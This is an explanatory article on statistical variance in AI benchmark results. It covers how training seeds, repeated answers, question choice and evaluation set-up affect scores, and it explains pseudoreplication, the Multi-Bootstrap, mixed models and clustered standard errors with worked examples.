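# Variance across training seeds and repeated tests in AI benchmark results, and what statistical reporting standards can require

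## What a benchmark score estimates and what can change it

A benchmark is a standardized test for artificial intelligence, made up of a set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Researchers use scores to compare models and methods, and developers publish them when they release a model. A single result can redirect the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. A score is a measurement, and repeating it would seldom give exactly the same number.

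Suppose model A solves 155 of 500 programming tasks (31 percent) and model B solves 165 (33 percent), with one attempt at each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) discusses almost this case. The researchers ran twelve combinations of model, surrounding software and sampling setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 reported problems from real software projects. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, scored from 28.8 to 32.4 percent in the same set-up.

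So a reader may conclude that B solved ten more tasks than A on that occasion. The reader can't be sure that B would win a rerun, or that it would win on 500 other tasks of the same sort. Comparing one model from each developer also gives very little evidence about whether B's developer has the better way of training models.

Repeating a test does not fix every fault in it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for this benchmark because of growing contamination, meaning that test material had entered training data. Contamination is a bias that shifts every run's score in the same direction, so ten runs would agree on a misleading number.

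### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what text it produces. Training starts from random weights. A program then feeds the model batches of text, has it predict hidden or upcoming words, and adjusts the weights to make the right words more likely. The program also shuffles the text, so the order of the batches is random too. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model. They drew the starting weights from a narrow bell curve around zero and trained each copy for two million steps, with 256 passages in every batch.

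After pre-training, post-training adapts the general-purpose model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The model learns from worked examples in supervised fine-tuning, then from its own attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning, where the program strengthens whatever led to success. The model samples these attempts at random, which is another way chance affects training. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns nothing from a task if every sampled attempt fails, so one lucky attempt can matter.

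A computer makes random choices using a generator that starts from a single number, the seed. Reusing a seed repeats the same sequence of choices. Changing the seed of a training run, called the training seed, changes the model's starting weights and the order of its data. People also use the term loosely for the run itself. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) lists initial weights, the shuffling of batches and the sampling of data as major sources of randomness in training. Each run ends in one trained model, a finished set of weights that the developer can test and release. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in the run.

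The research group Epoch AI explains how it runs the SWE-bench Verified benchmark on a page titled *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives a description of the problem, the project's code, tools for running commands and editing files, and a limit on how much text it may read and write. When it has finished, unit tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly) determine whether it passes. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, which leaves 484. In February 2026 it overhauled the software, the environments and the limits. When it then retested key models, their scores rose significantly.

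The model's answers also vary between attempts, because the software draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Results are usually summarized as pass@1, the probability that the model solves a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks. Most people estimate pass@1 from a single attempt per task, which is accurate on average but noisy.

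### What someone could repeat, and at what cost

Four kinds of repetition follow from this description, and their costs differ enormously.

| Repetition | What can change the score | Rough cost of one repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Draw new questions | The new set may suit the model better or worse | Weeks or months of expert work, then a test run |
| Answer again | The model samples different answers | The computing bill for a test run |
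| Rebuild the set-up | Prompts, tools, limits, machines or graders differ | Days of engineering, then a test run |
| Retrain the model | Initial weights, data order and training attempts differ | The whole training bill, then a test run |

Benchmark questions are expensive because people have to check them. SWE-bench Verified used 93 software developers, and three of them reviewed each task. Retraining BERT was affordable because each copy took four and a half days on 16 of Google's chips. Retraining a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, costs so much that developers almost never do it.

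Lists of the sources of variation have changed with the technology. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, named four for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and wrong labels in the test data. He did not include variation between repeated answers, since an ordinary classifier gives the same answer to the same input every time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, lists sampling, hardware, random events in the test environment and the evaluation procedure, all of which act on a finished model. It leaves out training, which accounted for two of Dietterich's four sources, probably because training is expensive, since nothing in how developers train models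 has made it less random.

### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose one model takes the 500-task test five times and scores 30, 30, 32, 34 and 34 percent, for a mean of 32. Variance measures the spread as an average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances are 4, 4, 0, 4 and 4, which add up to 16. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 4. (Dividing by four instead of five compensates for calculating the mean from the same scores.) The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2 points, and is roughly how far a single run tends to land from the mean.

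A standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have if the whole measurement were repeated many times. The mean of five runs varies less than a single run. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the mean is 2 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.9 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95 percent of repetitions. With plenty of data, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Five runs give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier rises to about 2.8, and the interval around a mean of 32 percent extends from 29.5 to 34.5 percent.

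That interval is for the average score the model would reach if it kept answering these same 500 tasks in the same set-up. It leaves out the variation that other tasks would add, which rerunning the same ones cannot measure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and always give the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. A rerun would reproduce the gap exactly. But if a model knows half of all such questions, its count varies from one set of 100 to the next with a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two could easily come from the choice of questions.

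Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For right-or-wrong marking, the standard error of a score is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Models A and B at the start of this section each have a standard error of about 2.1 points. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 3 points, and the 95% interval runs from B being almost 4 points worse than A to almost 8 points better. However, both models faced the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the standard error is usually smaller when the analyst compares them task by task before averaging. Miller recommends using this paired difference wherever the data allow.

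The right interval depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the score is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models in NIST's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Sometimes only the fixed set matters, as in Wang's example of a driving-theory test whose questions the authorities publish in advance. But most people who read a coding score care about code that is not in the test.

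Miller uses "resampling" to mean having the model answer each question several times, while Dietterich uses it for methods that reuse existing data, such as the bootstrap. To bootstrap a 500-task score, an analyst draws 500 results at random from the 500 recorded ones, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst computes a score from these results and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The spread of those scores estimates the standard error. Repeated answers take more computing time than a bootstrap, which runs in seconds, but they add new information about the model. A bootstrap can only reveal variation already in the data, so bootstrapping one trained model's results cannot show how a second training run would have scored.

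### Claims about a trained model and claims about a training procedure

Which of these repetitions a claim needs still depends on a distinction Dietterich drew in 1998 between evaluating a classifier and evaluating a learning algorithm. A company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and sells it in the instrument, so it needs to know how accurate that particular classifier is. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter has to choose the learning algorithm well, because the filter keeps learning from each customer's mail and produces a different classifier for every customer. Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, between the "artifact" that an experiment tested and the "procedure" that created it, which consists of the architecture, the training data, the method of setting the initial weights and the training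 objective.

The following two sentences are claims about a trained model:

- "The weights that the company released in March solve 33 percent of these 500 tasks."
- "Model B, as released, would solve more tasks of this kind than model A."

These two are claims about a training procedure:

- "Adding a stage of reinforcement learning raises coding scores by two points."
- "Leaving virology papers out of the training data produces models that know less virology."

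A customer choosing between two released models, or a regulator who wants to know whether one of them is dangerous, needs claims about those particular models. Neither needs to know how a model trained with a different seed would have scored, since nobody will deploy that model. A laboratory choosing the recipe for its next model, or anyone publishing a new training method, needs claims about how the method performs across seeds.

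The two kinds of claim have different experimental units, meaning the things that must be repeated independently to produce replicates. For a claim about a procedure, the unit is the training run. If one trained model answers each of 500 questions a thousand times, the half a million answers still count as one replicate. Dietterich concluded that accounting for randomness in training requires running the learning algorithm several times as part of the statistical test. For algorithms that are impractical to run more than once, he recommended a test that compares two classifiers on the same examples, but warned that it is appropriate only if one believes the variation from training is small.

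The spread between training runs is sometimes large. Deshmukh and colleagues trained a model three times with their post-training method, and the results scored 75, 31 and 69 percent on a mathematics benchmark, while repeated answers from any one checkpoint typically moved the score by less than a point. Among image generators, *The FID Lottery* (2026) found about three times as much spread between training seeds as between repeated samples from a fixed model. A "±" in a results table can stand for either kind of spread. *Projected Distillation* reports both kinds in different tables and explains which is which. Without that explanation, a reader could mistake a small error bar on one checkpoint for evidence about the method.

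Results from several seeds support only a limited claim if the training data stay the same. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises researchers to claim a gain only for that particular training set, because mislabelled or unusual examples harm some methods more than others. A broader claim would require varying the training data too.

### Three meanings of "reproducibility"

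People use "reproducibility" for at least three activities. The one that takes the least work is repeating the analysis, which means recomputing the score from the recorded answers. The result should match exactly, and if it doesn't, there is a mistake in the arithmetic or the code. The second is repeating the measurement, which means giving the same weights the same test again. The new score should match the old one to within the variation from answers and set-up. The third is repeating the experiment, which means following the training recipe again from a new seed and testing the resulting model.

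The established terms do not match these activities, and the fields that use them disagree about their meanings. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) gives a history of the confusion. In psychology, according to *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, reproducibility may mean redoing an experiment completely. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's main professional society, used "replication" when a different team obtained the result with the same set-up and "reproducibility" when the set-up also differed. It swapped the two terms in 2020, a change that its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* called relatively minor. A paper from 2019 and a paper from 2021 can therefore both follow the ACM's definitions but use the same term with opposite meanings.

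Neither version depends on whether anyone trained the model again. An outside team that downloads released weights, runs the same test and gets the same score has reproduced the result in the ACM's current sense, although all the evidence still comes from one training run. When a developer retrains its own model from a new seed, computer scientists call it repeatability, because the team and the set-up are the same. They would use the same word if the developer had only run the test a second time.

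## How statistics separates sources of variance

To measure every source of variation at once, a laboratory could train the same recipe several times and have each trained model answer the same questions several times. The results would form a table with one mark for each combination of training seed, question and attempt. Statisticians in education have analysed such tables for decades, because an exam mark can depend on the pupil, the questions and the examiner. Their method, generalizability theory, splits the variance of a measurement among its sources and uses the parts to plan a better measurement. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied it to small neural networks that learn to find an object on a grid.

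### A mark as a sum of effects

Suppose a model trained from one seed makes one attempt at one question. Its mark y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The repeated-measures model treats the mark as a sum of five parts:

y = μ + a + b + c + e

- μ is the overall mean, the average mark over every seed the laboratory might have used and every question of this kind.
- a is the seed effect. It is positive if this training run produced a model that is better than average across all questions.
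- b is the question effect. It is positive if models from this recipe find the question easier than average.
- c is the seed-by-question interaction. One run may turn out strong in geometry and weak in probability, and another run the reverse, even if both get the same total.
- e is the answer noise, the part that changes when the same model attempts the same question again.

The last four parts average to zero and vary independently of one another. Their variances, written A, B, C and E in the same order, are the variance components.

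This sum is a simplification when answers are marked right or wrong, because the variance of an answer then depends on how often the model gets the question right. The variance is 0.25 for a question it gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99 percent of the time. E is therefore an average over questions with quite different variances.

An analyst with only one trained model cannot separate all of these components. Wang splits the variance of a single model's marks into data variance, which comes from the questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the answers. Prediction variance is E. Data variance combines B and C, because the analyst cannot tell from one model whether a question is hard for the whole recipe or only for this run. A, the seed effect, does not appear because it raises or lowers all of the model's marks by the same amount and so does not affect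 how they differ.

### Fixed and random effects, crossed and nested designs

An analyst treats seeds or questions as a random effect if they represent a larger population that the claim is about, and as a fixed effect if the claim concerns only the ones in the experiment. The same 500 questions can therefore be a fixed effect in one analysis and a random effect in another. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) gives the example of regularization strength, a training setting that controls how strongly extreme weights are penalized. An analyst makes this setting a random effect to find out how much variance it contributes, but can make it a fixed effect and estimate a coefficient for it to find out how it interacts with some property of the test data.

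Seeds and questions are crossed if every trained model answers every question. Answers are nested within combinations of model and question, because each answer belongs to only one combination, and the third attempt at one question has no connection with the third attempt at another. Training can also have nested stages. Sellam and colleagues built five systems on top of each of their pre-trained BERT models, using a different seed for each system. The five systems built on the same model share any random variation from its pre-training, so they are not five independent runs of the whole training procedure.

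Benchmarks usually produce crossed designs, since every model answers the same questions. This makes paired differences possible, but it also means that training more models with the same recipe doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

### The variance of an average score

Let S be the number of training seeds, N the number of questions and K the number of answers that each model gives to each question. If seeds and questions are both random, the variance of the average score is

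A/S + B/N + C/(SN) + E/(SNK)

Each component shrinks in proportion to the number of independent draws of it. The seed effect has S draws, however many questions each model answers, and the question effect has N, however many models answer each question. Each combination of seed and question adds a draw of the interaction, and each answer adds a draw of the noise.

In an invented example, A = 0.0001, B = 0.10, C = 0.05 and E = 0.08. This value of A means that models from different seeds differ in true ability with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The four components add up to about 0.23, the variance of right-or-wrong marks that average about 64 percent. The laboratory has trained one model and takes four answers to each of 500 questions.

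| Claim | Variance of the score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| How good this model is on these questions | E/(NK) = 0.00004 | 0.63 points |
| How good this model is on new questions of the same kind | B/N + C/N + E/(NK) = 0.00034 | 1.84 points |
| How good the procedure is, from one training run | A + B/N + C/N + E/(NK) = 0.00044 | 2.10 points |
| How good the procedure is, from five training runs | A/5 + B/N + C/(5N) + E/(5NK) = 0.000248 | 1.57 points |

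The first three rows have the same score, calculated from the same 2,000 answers. Changing only the claim more than triples the standard error from the first row to the third.

Now suppose the laboratory wants a better estimate of the procedure but can't afford a second training run, so it writes more questions. With 5,000 questions the standard error falls from 2.10 to 1.16 points, and with 50,000 it falls to 1.02. It can't fall below 1.00, the square root of A, because with only one training run S is 1 and A/S stays at 0.0001. Collecting more answers to the original 500 questions helps even less, since an unlimited number of answers to each would lower the standard error only to 2.00.

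With 500 questions, training more models cannot reduce the standard error below 1.41 points, because B/N remains however many runs are averaged. A laboratory with 2,500 questions could get below this limit by giving each of five runs a separate set of 500. Seeds and questions would no longer be crossed, and the standard error of the average would be 0.94 points, compared with 1.57 when all five runs share one set. However, the runs would be harder to compare with one another, since one might have had easier questions.

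### Estimating the components

In a real experiment the components are unknown and have to be estimated. The classical method, analysis of variance, starts with the innermost source and works outwards. The variance among a model's repeated answers to the same question gives E directly. Next, the analyst averages the K answers for each combination of model and question and subtracts the value expected from the model's overall score and the question's difficulty. The variance that remains is C plus E/K, so subtracting E/K leaves C.

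On a fixed set of questions, the variance of the models' overall scores is A + C/N + E/(NK), where A is the seed component. In the example this is 0.00024, which gives a standard deviation between runs of 1.55 points, although the standard deviation in general ability is only 1.0 point. The rest of the variance comes from the interaction (C/N), because some runs happen to do better on these 500 questions, and from answer noise (E/(NK)). The analyst subtracts both terms to estimate A. If A is small, the estimate can be negative, and analysts then report it as zero.

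Estimates of A are also imprecise when there are few runs. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation calculated from five scores extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

Some designs make a component impossible to estimate. A single training run gives no information about A, and a single answer per question does not separate C from E. *DEPART* (2026), which analyses how language models perform on several benchmarks in several languages, has one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language. Its statistical model leaves out the three-way interaction because including it "would simply re-label noise".

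An analyst can estimate how much a model's total score varies between retakes by running the test several times and calculating the variance of the totals. A much more precise method is to calculate the variance of the answers to each question separately, average these variances, and divide by the number of questions, N. In Wang's simulation of 100 coin-flip questions with five attempts each, estimates from the first method had about 500 times as much variance. The second method fails for training seeds because it works only when chance acts separately on each question. A seed affects all the questions at once, and dividing by N wrongly shrinks that common effect. In the worked example, the seed contributes A + C/N, or 0.0002, to the variance of one model's total on a fixed test, but the second method gives (A + C)/N, which is about half as much. The error grows as A increases relative to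 C/N.

Reveron-Fonseca applied the full analysis to two kinds of network, one with memory and one without. Each network had to pick up a red ball on a seven-by-seven grid while seeing only the squares in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca trained each kind from 30 seeds, tested every trained network on 64 maps, which take the place of questions here, and then repeated the test three times. For the network without memory, the variance components were 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for the interaction between seeds and maps, and 0.1313 for noise.

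In these figures, seeds account for little more than 1 percent of the variance of a single mark. But a run's score is an average over 64 maps, and averaging divides the variance from the interaction and from noise by 64 while leaving the seed component unchanged. More than half of the variance between the scores of different runs therefore comes from the seed effect, and 37 percent from noise.

The variance components also show what to repeat. Most of the spread in final scores was real variation between runs, so repeating evaluations helps little. Detecting a five-point gap between the two kinds of network would take 43 pairs of runs with one evaluation each, and 36 pairs with three. Reveron-Fonseca also examined a yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task, which required passing a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. For this verdict, 76 percent of the variance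 was noise, and replaying the same checkpoints changed the result for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share of runs that pass would take 93 pairs with one evaluation per run, but only 46 with three. For claims about new maps, the number of maps limited precision. With 64 maps, no number of seeds could narrow the interval for the memory-free network to plus or minus five points. The planning method also applies to language models, but the sizes of the components do not, because these networks had only about 3,000 and 11,000 weights.

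Some researchers condense the components into a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from the differences a test is meant to detect. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, uses the variance between test-takers as the numerator. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* uses the variance between test sentences, because sentences are its objects of interest. Differences in difficulty lower the first coefficient and raise the second, so a coefficient is hard to interpret unless researchers state which objects the test is meant to tell apart.

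### Pseudoreplication

Suppose the laboratory in the worked example has its one model answer each of the 500 questions 20 times. An analyst who treats the 10,000 answers as independent divides 0.23 by 10,000, takes the square root and gets a standard error of 0.48 points. For a claim about how this model would do on new questions, the correct standard error is 1.75 points, because the answers cover only 500 different questions. For a claim about the training procedure, it is 2.02 points, more than four times the analyst's 0.48, because the answers also all come from one training run. If the laboratory had collected the 10,000 answers from five runs, with four answers per question from each, the standard error for the procedure would have been 1.57 points.

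This mistake is called pseudoreplication, a term from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment is not replicated, even if there are many samples, or when the replicates are not independent. In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different rates on a lake bottom at depths of one metre and ten metres. The researcher places eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags can validly show that the two spots differ, but it cannot show that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

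Each bag corresponds to a benchmark answer and each spot to a trained model. In a related example, Hurlbert described the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the experimental units. Replicates at levels other than the experimental unit, such as extra bags at one spot, are often optional or unnecessary. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27 percent of 176 experimental studies published since 1960, and in 48 percent of those that used inferential statistics.

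By this definition, researchers can train one model and publish its score with an error bar based on questions without committing pseudoreplication. "Our model scored 64 percent, plus or minus 3.6" is a sound statement about a trained model on questions like these. Researchers commit pseudoreplication when they run each method once and use an error bar from the same questions to support a claim about the training method, such as "Our new training method adds three points".

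*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the same mistake in computer networking. A student simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a tiny standard error with n equal to one million, but the run is only "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Krishnamachari warns that intervals calculated this way can be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The simplest remedy is to reduce each independent run to a single number, such as its average delay, and calculate the statistics from those numbers.

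This remedy works for benchmark scores as long as the claim is limited to the questions in the test. Five run-level scores from the worked example would have a standard deviation of about 1.55 points, and their mean would have a standard error of 0.69. That is the correct standard error for the procedure's performance on these 500 questions. It leaves out B, which affects all five scores equally, so the standard error for new questions of the same kind is larger, at 1.57.

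Schank and Koehnle complained in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* that the concept of pseudoreplication had become a doctrine for judging manuscripts and research proposals while receiving very little critical analysis. Hurlbert himself wrote, twenty years after his original article, that certain experiments without replicated treatments do allow valid tests, so a missing replicate does not automatically make a study worthless. But an analyst who wants to extend the result of one training run to the procedure still needs a value for A. If the experiment cannot supply it, the value has to come from other training runs or from an assumption, and readers can then judge whether it is plausible.

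### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues designed a bootstrap for experiments with several training seeds and a limited number of test questions. An ordinary bootstrap redraws one list of results. The Multi-Bootstrap starts from a table with a row for each question and a column for each seed, and works as follows:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement.
2. Separately, draw as many columns as the table has, also with replacement.
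3. Keep the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet, calculate a score for each drawn column, and average the scores.
4. Repeat this many times, for instance 1,000. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty from seeds and questions together.

When each pre-training run has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure averages over them within each redraw so that they do not count as extra replicates of pre-training.

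The three designs for comparing two methods include paired and unpaired designs. In a paired design, the researcher applies a change to each existing pre-trained model and compares the model before and after. Every redraw uses the same seeds and questions for both versions, so the variation they share cancels in the difference and the design can detect smaller effects. In an unpaired design, the two methods have separate training runs, for example because their architectures differ. Each redraw still uses the same questions for both methods but draws their seeds independently, which treats the errors from the two sets of seeds as uncorrelated. The resulting interval is, if anything, too wide, unless seeds that raise one method's score tend to lower the other's, which Sellam and colleagues consider unlikely.

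The remaining design compares several runs of one method with a single fixed baseline, such as a human score or someone else's published model. Nobody can estimate how much the baseline would have changed with another seed. Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval from the method's runs, reporting where the baseline falls relative to it, and interpreting the result conservatively.

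One of their comparisons shows why it matters to redraw both seeds and occupations. They had modified BERT's training text to weaken the link between gender and occupation, and asked whether training on this text from the beginning reduced a bias score more than adding it at the end. They had 25 runs of each version and test sentences about 60 occupations. The average bias score was 0.192 with the text used from the beginning and 0.256 with it added at the end. The p-value (here, the share of redraws in which the difference points the other way) was 0.005 when they redrew only the seeds, 0.053 when they redrew only the occupations, and 0.132 when they redrew both. A researcher who considered only seeds would have reported a clear improvement that might well not have held for other occupations.

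The Multi-Bootstrap assumes that the seeds are independent draws from the possible seeds and that the questions are independent draws from a population of questions. It does not assume that scores follow any particular distribution. The proof that it works also requires that the score be an average over questions and that there be many seeds and many questions. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to many other measures. Their bias score is a correlation across occupations, not an average, so it depends on this conjecture.

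With few seeds, the method tends to underestimate the seed component of the variance. With five seeds, the redraws reproduce on average only four fifths of that component, and with one seed they reproduce none of it.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) proposed redrawing the rows and columns of a table independently, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) summarizes the mathematical results on this method. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed random effects, and that redrawing rows and columns separately mildly overestimates the variance. This happens because a redraw that picks the same question twice and the same seed twice counts the chance error in their shared cell four times. In the worked example with five training runs, the method would give a standard error of about 1.70 points on average, compared with a true value of 1.57. This is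 close enough for most purposes, and an interval that is slightly too wide is less harmful than one that leaves out a source of variation.

### Mixed models and NIST AI 800-3

The Multi-Bootstrap gives one combined standard error and does not estimate A, B, C and E individually. Analysts who want the components can fit a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is "mixed" because it can contain both fixed and random effects and "generalized" because the effects do not have to add up on the scale of the marks. For right-or-wrong marks, they usually add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a model's chance of a right answer from 50 to 73 percent on one question but only from 95 to 98 percent on another. Fitted chances on this scale cannot exceed 100 percent, whereas they can when effects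 add up in percentage points.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) recommended this approach to AI evaluators. It defines benchmark accuracy as accuracy on the fixed questions and generalized accuracy as accuracy on all similar questions. These measures correspond to the top two rows of the table above, where the standard errors for the same model are 0.63 and 1.84 points, respectively.

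Keller and colleagues compared GLMMs with "regression-free" methods, which calculate averages and standard errors directly from the scores. They tested the methods on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier models, accessed through the developers' APIs. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

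The simplest method is to calculate an ordinary standard error, treating each question as an observation. According to NIST's summary, this makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide because it includes variation between questions, which should be excluded when the test is fixed. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy, and running more trials per question narrows it. Generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) gave even narrower intervals and similar accuracy estimates. NIST adds that this holds when the GLMM is well specified, meaning that its equation suits the data.

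A GLMM also splits the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83 percent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the tables than on the fallacies, but their accuracy varied more from question to question on the tables. Because each answer is marked right or wrong, an average of 83 percent fixes the total variance at about 0.14, so a larger share within questions leaves a smaller share between them. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore gain more precision from extra attempts per question on the fallacies than on the tables, where the score depends more on having enough different questions.

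The fitted difficulty of each question is useful for checking a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

GLMMs require more assumptions than the regression-free methods. The usual version assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, that attempts are independent given the model and the question, and that the equation includes every interaction that matters. A benchmark with very easy and nearly impossible questions but few in between would violate the bell-curve assumption. According to NIST, GLMMs provide some ways to check their assumptions, and a failed check can reveal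 problems in the benchmark's design. Like any method for generalized accuracy, GLMMs also assume that the questions are a fair sample of some larger population, which is hard to verify if the writers chose difficult questions on purpose.

NIST splits variance into between-question and within-question components, with no component for training seeds. An analyst could add a random effect for training seed to a GLMM and estimate A along with the other components, but only with data from repeated training runs of the same recipe. Results from 22 different models cannot be used to estimate A, however many questions the models answer.

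## Variance from the choice of test questions

Measuring how much training seeds matter takes more than one training run. A single test run, however, contains many questions, often hundreds, so anyone with the graded answers can estimate how much the score would change if the test had used other questions. This estimate relies on Miller's assumption that the questions are a random draw from a larger population, which is literally true of few benchmarks.

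### When questions count as a sample

Only claims about questions beyond those in the test need this assumption. It is reasonable when the test questions represent a kind of task and another set would have served equally well. A company that tests a coding assistant on 200 problems picked at random from its own bug tracker satisfies it exactly. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) lists cases where the claim should cover only the fixed set, such as reporting performance on a published benchmark or auditing a bank of exam questions. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) adds an example from medicine. A researcher who uses a language model to screen abstracts for a literature review and knows the correct decision for every abstract has the complete population for that review. An interval makes sense only if it refers to something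 wider, such as other reviews.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes that the gap between two models on the specific questions in a test is a fixed quantity, so it needs no hypothesis test. That is right only if each model gives the same answers every time it takes the test.

Sometimes an evaluator wants the score on a whole benchmark but can run only part of it. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats the benchmark as the population. Its method uses earlier models' results to choose informative questions, and it matched the precision of uniform random sampling with as few as a fifth of the queries.

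With simple random sampling, the variance of an estimate of the full-benchmark score is the usual variance multiplied by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of questions run and N is the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model that gives the same answer to a question every time scores 50 percent on 1,000 questions drawn from 5,000. As an estimate of its score on new questions of the same kind, this result has a variance of 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025, and a standard error of 1.58 points. As an estimate of its score on all 5,000, it has a variance of 0.0002 and a standard error of 1.41 points. The difference between the two variances, 0.00005, equals 0.25/5,000, the variance from the original choice of the 5,000 questions. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) gives the general form of this split.

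### The standard error of a mean

The standard error of an average mark is the standard deviation of the marks divided by the square root of the number of questions:

SE = √( Σ(s − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

Here s is the mark on one question and s̄ is the average mark. For right-or-wrong marks this is almost exactly √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula given earlier. With one answer per question, it already includes the chance variation in the answers. It is largest when p is 50 percent:

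| Questions | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | ± 17.9 |
| 164 (the coding test HumanEval) | 3.9 points | ± 7.7 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ± 4.4 |
| 5,000 (the mathematics test MATH) | 0.7 points | ± 1.4 |

At 90 percent the standard errors are 0.6 times as large. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The shorter formula is meant for answers marked right or wrong, and it gives wrong results when answers can earn partial marks. If a model earned exactly half marks on every question, the marks would not vary, but √(p(1 − p)/n) would still give the largest possible standard error. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which applied the formula to fractional scores and so made some of its intervals too wide.

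### Questions that come in groups

Both formulas assume that the questions entered the test independently. Reading tests break this assumption, because they ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, correct for it:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If marks within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If all the marks in a group are always the same, each group counts as a single observation.

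Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Precision depends on the square of the ratio between the two standard errors, so DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 about as much as 700. For RACE-H, the effective number of questions is less than a fifth below the actual number.

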